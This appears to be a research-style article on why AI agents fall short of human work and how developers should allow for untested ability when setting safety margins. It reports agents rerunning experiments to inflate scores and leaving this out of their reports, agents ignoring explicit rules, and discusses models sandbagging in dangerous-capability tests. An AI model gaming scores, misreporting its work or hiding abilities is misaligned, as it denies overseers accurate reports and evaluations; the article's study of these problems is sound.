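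Automatic tests can miss such shortcomings. In a 2025 research update, METR had an agent attempt 18 tasks from open-source software projects. Its code passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to merge without further work. The agent used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model, so the percentages probably don't apply to current agents. The difference between passing tests and being ready to merge may still matter, since code can pass every test yet be poorly documented or hard to maintain.

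In everyday use, people still take part in most of the work. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure is weaker evidence of what agents can't do, because it covers everything from one sentence of advice to hours of programming, and some engineers may have stepped in to save time when the agent would eventually have succeeded.

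These failures have four main causes: missing context, the agent's poor judgement of its own work, unreliability and unclear goals. Scaffolds can help with all four, but more with some than with others.

### Missing context

A scaffold can supply much of the missing context by giving the agent access to a company's files, messages and past projects. In the shop repair, reading the price file was enough. But no search tool can find a fact that exists only in an employee's memory. The agent can ask about it, but it then depends on a person to answer.

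More context doesn't always solve the problem. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphics, but the model still produced a cluttered chart where a human designer made a simple one.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a more direct test. Two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had to invent a technique for improving a model after its main training. The technique had to match the gain from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

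On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But it also made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared the methods after similar running times. Even that small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. In the full report, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is practically no improvement.

The researchers then tested agents that already had the idea. They gave Fable 5 the text of the SDPO paper, while two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had apparently memorised it. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. None of the three matched the original result. Knowing the idea seems to have helped Astra, but the agents also had trouble carrying it out, and more documents wouldn't fix that.

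People also pick up context by doing a job repeatedly. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that models showed little sign of learning from repeated attempts at a complex board game. Agents did better on ARC-AGI-3 when they could revise their notes and tools, which suggests that a scaffold can help with some games, but it is unclear how far this extends to office work.

### Poor judgement of the agent's own work

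Kirgis and colleagues studied this problem by giving agents the main research questions of two AI papers that were not yet public. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold. They had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits and full web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, and the directions they proposed were close to the authors' own. The authors still rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them when the results were poor, and presented these weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed their approach after that. They finished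 with hours left and more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

Adding AI reviewers didn't solve the problem. The agents sent them drafts dozens of times, and the reviewers never recommended acceptance. They also raised many of the objections that the human authors later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of running better experiments. So the scaffold could detect poor work, but the agents either couldn't identify the right fix or didn't carry it out.

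*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the study, reports that the researchers disagree about why the agents failed. Some attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents became fixed on their early conclusions. If an agent is stuck on an early conclusion, the scaffold could start a new agent with the data but without the old plan. A similar handoff improved results in the poetry experiment described earlier. But a new agent probably wouldn't help if the model can't think of a better experiment, because it would be a copy of the same model.

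The study covered only two papers. The reviewers knew that agents had written the submissions, and they may have preferred their own approach. The scaffold is less likely to explain the failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex repeated nearly all of them on one of the two questions. But newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

Agents in other experiments misjudged their results in ways that software could catch. In one of Epoch AI's office tasks, GPT-6 Astra set a token budget so low that 22% of the runs in its pilot experiment ended without an answer. It then described these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A scaffold could flag every unfinished run and require the agent to explain it before writing its conclusions.

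The agents in Owen and Bye's experiment reran almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its final report, and Sol's report left them out. This looks more like reward hacking than poor judgement, because both models had recognised that the reruns would inflate their scores. A scaffold could repeat the final method several times with new random settings and report the average, regardless of what the agent writes in its report.

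Judging quality is harder when no such check exists. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that reviews its own drafts may therefore pick the wrong one, and a second copy of the same model may have the same preferences.

### Unreliability

An agent that usually succeeds may still need a person to check everything, because nobody knows in advance which results are wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures this with 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, and within each family the wording, names or layout change but the task stays the same.

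Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that a random selection of four answers is entirely correct is

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4).

Pass^4 is much stricter than pass@4, which requires only one success. A model that gets a question right five times out of six has a pass@4 of 100% but a pass^4 of 5/15, or 33%. For a whole family, Kelly and colleagues multiply the four pass^4 values, so the model has to get all 16 answers right.

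| Model | Correct on one attempt | Correct on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

The top five models scored 96% to 98% on single attempts and averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. If errors were random and evenly spread, a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only 61% of families. The models did better because their errors were concentrated on a few questions.

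On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A scaffold can reduce the occasional errors by taking a majority vote over several answers. If a model is right five times out of six, the majority of three independent answers is right about 93% of the time. Voting doesn't help with questions the model always gets wrong, because every vote is for a wrong answer.

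Longer reasoning doesn't help much with the most common errors either. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects or misjudging positions, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3.1 points on visual questions. A tool for enlarging part of an image might help more, but the models had no tools in this test.

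These figures overstate how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. People averaged 90.8% on the benchmark's original questions, so many of them might also fail to answer 16 out of 16 correctly. Still, even rare mistakes add up over a long task.

### Unclear goals

People often ask for less than they need. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of 50 simulated tax cases, includes a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 and asks whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for her taxes. An agent correctly answered that either date would qualify her for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't mention that she would stop qualifying around the end of August 2027, which could be expensive if the sale fell through and she had to find another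 buyer.

A scaffold could help by giving the agent a checklist that includes deadlines. People would then help by preparing the checklist rather than by stepping into each case, so one expert's work can serve thousands of clients. But the checklist covers only problems the expert thought of, and some goals depend on facts only the client knows. For example, the agent would have to ask Anna whether she cares more about a quick sale than about the tax.

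Research has the same difficulty on a larger scale, because somebody has to decide which question is worth answering. When an agent chooses its own question, a weak paper may come from a poor idea, poor execution or both. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, separates these causes by giving the agent a research direction from an earlier paper's author. Success would show that the agent can carry out a scientist's idea, but the scientist would still have supplied the goal.

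Agents can also fail when the instructions are clear. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study ignored explicit rules about how long to explore, how often to request reviews and how long the paper could be. These failures are among the easiest for a scaffold to fix, because ordinary software can keep time, schedule reviews and reject a paper that is too long.

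## How should safety decisions allow for untested ability?

Before releasing a model, a developer has to judge whether it is below a danger threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards. The test score measures only what the developer's own evaluators got out of the model in the time they had. After release, other people may write a better scaffold, pay for more tokens or fine-tune the model. The developer therefore needs a safety margin, an allowance for ability that the test missed or that later enhancements will add.

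### Adding a margin

Suppose a company tests a model on a set of cyberattack tasks. Its experts judge that a model that can complete 60% of them would seriously help criminals, so the company would add identity checks and closer monitoring if the model reached that score. The model scores 48%, and the next test is in six months.

| Step | Change | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Score in the company's test | – | 48% |
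| Attackers use eight times as many tokens (three doublings, 3 points each) | +9 points | 57% |
| Somebody publishes a better scaffold within six months | +5 points | 62% |

If the company went by the score alone, it would release the model with its ordinary safeguards, but once it allows for the margin, it should act as if the model had crossed the threshold.

The company could check the 9 points by running the test with eight times the tokens, but it can't check the 5 points because nobody has written the scaffold yet. If the scaffold actually added only 2 points, the estimate would be 59% and the decision would change back.

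The right margin also depends on what each mistake would cost. Let *p* be the chance that attackers get the model above the threshold, *L* the loss that the safeguards would then prevent, and *C* the cost of the safeguards. They are worth adding if

*pL* > *C*.

Safeguards that cost $10 million and would prevent a loss of $200 million are worth adding whenever *p* is above 5%. When the possible harm is this much larger than the cost, a margin that covers only the expected gain is too small.

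### Matching the people of concern

A score normally shows the least that a model can do, but a safety decision needs an upper limit on what anyone will do with it. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety group, explains how a test could set that limit. The evaluator uses a stand-in at least as capable as the people of concern, which the post calls a bounding adversary. If a strong team can't get dangerous results from the model, weaker attackers shouldn't be able to either.

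The evaluator first chooses a measure of harm, such as the number of hidden weaknesses a model inserts into a company's code each month. The evaluator then builds a similar but safer task, gets the best possible performance on it, and uses the result to estimate the worst harm in real use.

For human attackers, the argument depends on how the test team's labour and skill compare with the attackers'. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all lone terrorists and are more skilled on average. The comparison is less reassuring for cybercrime, where attackers may outnumber any test team and include specialists.

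The argument also assumes that the test team has tools at least as good as the attackers' and a budget at least as large, that results on the substitute task reasonably predict results on the real one, and that conditions stay the same. Conditions soon change, so Redwood recommends repeating the tests as scaffolds and training methods improve. When somebody publishes a better scaffold, the test team can use it too.

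### Novices, well-funded groups and the model itself

The same model can have a different elicitation gap for each actor. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets one weapons threshold for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. It sets another for well-resourced teams, such as those with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, that are trying to develop new ones. A separate threshold covers AI systems that could carry out sabotage themselves. The table shows how the tests might differ for each actor.

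| | Novice | Well-funded group | Model acting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Follows instructions but can't judge the answers | Writes scaffolds, fine-tunes models and checks results | Its own, including any ability it hid during tests |
| Money | A subscription | Millions of dollars | The computing that its developer provides |
| Access | The public product | The public product or stolen weights | The developer's code and internal tools |
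| Matching test | Published scaffolds and a few attempts | Custom scaffolds, fine-tuning and many attempts | The developer's best scaffold, with no human help |

Suppose a model solves a difficult problem in 3% of attempts. A novice who can't recognise the right answer will nearly always use a wrong one. A group that can check 100 answers has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. So pass@1 is closer to what the novice can achieve, and pass@100 is closer to what the group can achieve. The novice can also catch up with the group suddenly when someone publishes a scaffold, because people can use a scaffold without being able to write one.

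For a model acting alone, the developer may already be the one trying hardest to bring out its ability. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google DeepMind warns that other actors may put much more effort into elicitation than its own risk assessors do, but it doesn't expect this for AI research. There it may also judge a model by how much it has sped up the company's own work, which is reasonable as long as the model isn't holding back.

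### When fine-tuning doesn't reveal an ability

A model might do something in real use that it avoided in the test. Evaluators often start with a "helpful-only" version of the model, which is trained not to refuse requests, but this version could still underperform on a few tasks that matter. Redwood therefore considers fine-tuning the model on the dangerous ability itself and describes several ways this can fail.

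The training may miss the relevant tasks. If an evaluator has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on five and tests it on the other five, the model may be sandbagging on only one of the test tasks, such as colluding with other AI systems. Training on that task too would fix this, but it might also teach the model a new ability, which would make the score too high.

The demonstrations may also be worse than what the model can do. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents check their scores about eight times as often as people do, so a model trained to copy people could lose a method that suits it better. Training on human grades could have a similar effect if the graders can't recognise the better answer.

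Even with good demonstrations, training may not change the behaviour. Expert demonstrations are expensive, so there may be too few. If the model underperforms on only a few tasks in a large set, improving on them barely reduces the average error, so training does little to correct them. In reinforcement learning, a model could avoid trying the best strategies, so training would never reward them. Redwood suggests that people propose strategies and check that the model really pursues them.

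Redwood still expects a few examples to be enough in many cases, because "do not sandbag" is simple to learn. The password experiments support this, though only for failures that researchers had planted. Redwood also judged that models at the time weren't capable of such targeted sandbagging. Developers now check for it. For example, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on deliberate underperformance in its weapons tests.

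### Released weights

Redwood's argument works best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers, because the developer can then add safeguards or restrict access if a retest shows that the model has become more dangerous. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon from the start, withholding it from the general public in September 2026.

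Once the weights are public, the developer can still retest the model but can't recall it. Anyone can fine-tune it, remove its safeguards and spend as much as they can afford on running it. Redwood doubts that a developer could find a stand-in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

The margin also has to cover a much longer period when a company publishes the model's weights. In the invented example, suppose better scaffolds keep adding 5 points every six months. A company that hosts the model and retests it that often needs to add 5 points to its estimate. A company that publishes the weights needs to add 30 points to cover three years, which raises the estimate to 87%.

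Progress might slow, and attackers might have better models by then anyway. Google DeepMind takes the second point into account, reasoning that a release adds little risk if equally capable models are already public with few safeguards. It also allows weights to be released if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks. The argument about public models may be right for a single release, but if every developer uses it, each can justify its own release by pointing to the others' models.

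### What the rules require

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, according to *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the law firm Latham & Watkins. The obligations it covers took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to start a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

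The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises Appendix 3.2 of the Code, which covers elicitation. Developers who sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. The methods must match the capabilities of likely misusers and the way people are expected to use the model. They can include fine-tuning the model or changing the scaffold, tools, prompts or computing budget. A developer who tested only a plain prompt would probably not meet these requirements.

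The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, also requires developers to consider the software that others may foreseeably build the model into. They must run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, which can include a change in the computing power available when the model runs. The Code requires safety margins, but METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template based on the Code, describes them only as "appropriate".

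The leading companies' documents don't give a figure either. OpenAI describes its approach in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also its published framework under a California law.

| Company | Version | Allowance for untested ability | When the company looks again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | No set margin; the company explains its reasoning in public risk reports | Every three to six months, and when a new model is significantly more capable or riskier |
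| OpenAI | No version number or date | Treats one round of elicitation as a lower bound and adds "appropriate safety margins" | Decides every six months whether to update its report, or sooner after a major change |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | An alert threshold meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level | Before a new model's first release, after large gains in ability, and more often if progress is fast |

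OpenAI's approach is closest to the invented example. The company has treated some models as having crossed a threshold without direct evidence that they had, because it couldn't rule out the possibility.

Google DeepMind is the most explicit about scaffolds. Its evaluators try to use suitable scaffolds and computing budgets to assess the systems that people are likely to build with the model. But if a model reaches an alert threshold and the company judges it still far from the critical level, the company may move the threshold as part of its response. This could correct a badly placed threshold or shrink the margin before the critical level just when it is needed. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

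Anthropic's policy doesn't specify how hard its evaluators must try to elicit abilities. Its extra reports between the regular ones are for new models, so the effects of a better public scaffold for an old model could go unreported until the next regular report. Other companies' policies may not cover elicitation at all; METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found it in seven of 12 policies.

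### Are margins arbitrary?

Anthropic once had more exact rules. It spent 1% of compute on elicitation and aimed for a sixfold scaling buffer between its models and a danger threshold. It dropped both figures in version 2.0 of its policy, in October 2024, because new research could make specific methods outdated and the science wasn't mature enough to predict the right buffer. In its record of policy updates (2026), Anthropic admits that one set of tests hadn't been designed to establish the buffer, and that others had left out basic techniques such as picking the best of several answers. It judged that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

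Past gains from scaffolding are also a poor guide to how large a safety margin should be, because a better scaffold may help a newer model much less than it helped older ones, as happened on SWE-bench Verified.

However, a developer that adds no margin assumes that nobody will do better than its own evaluators. A rough margin with published reasons is easier to defend. In the invented example, the company only has to judge whether a gain of 12 points is plausible, which doesn't require an exact forecast. It can also record each forecast and compare it with the gain that outsiders later achieve. If nine out of ten past models gained less than 12 points in six months, the company would have some evidence for its next margin.

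A margin can also be too large. Safeguards block some legitimate users, and if the margin is so large that every new model crosses the threshold, the test no longer helps the company decide which models need safeguards.

### Can elicitation spread dangerous methods?

A thorough attempt to elicit a dangerous ability may produce prompts, scaffolds, training data or a fine-tuned model that an attacker would want. Even naming the most effective technique in a report could save attackers weeks of work.

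The developer can keep these materials as secure as the model's weights, and publish the score and the effort spent but not the method. Anthropic's policy allows the company to remove information from its public risk reports if people could use that information to cause harm, but it must disclose the removal. If the model has crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research and the removal would prevent readers from judging the risk, the company must give outside reviewers a nearly complete version. Readers may have to trust the company about models below that threshold.

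Some tests may need to take place inside government. OpenAI notes that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and says it will work with national security bodies on how to assess that risk.

Evaluators can also use safer substitute tasks, as Redwood describes. For example, a model might have to break into a simulated network or carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that requires similar skills. The developer then has to estimate how well success on the substitute predicts success on the real task, and allow for that uncertainty in the margin too.
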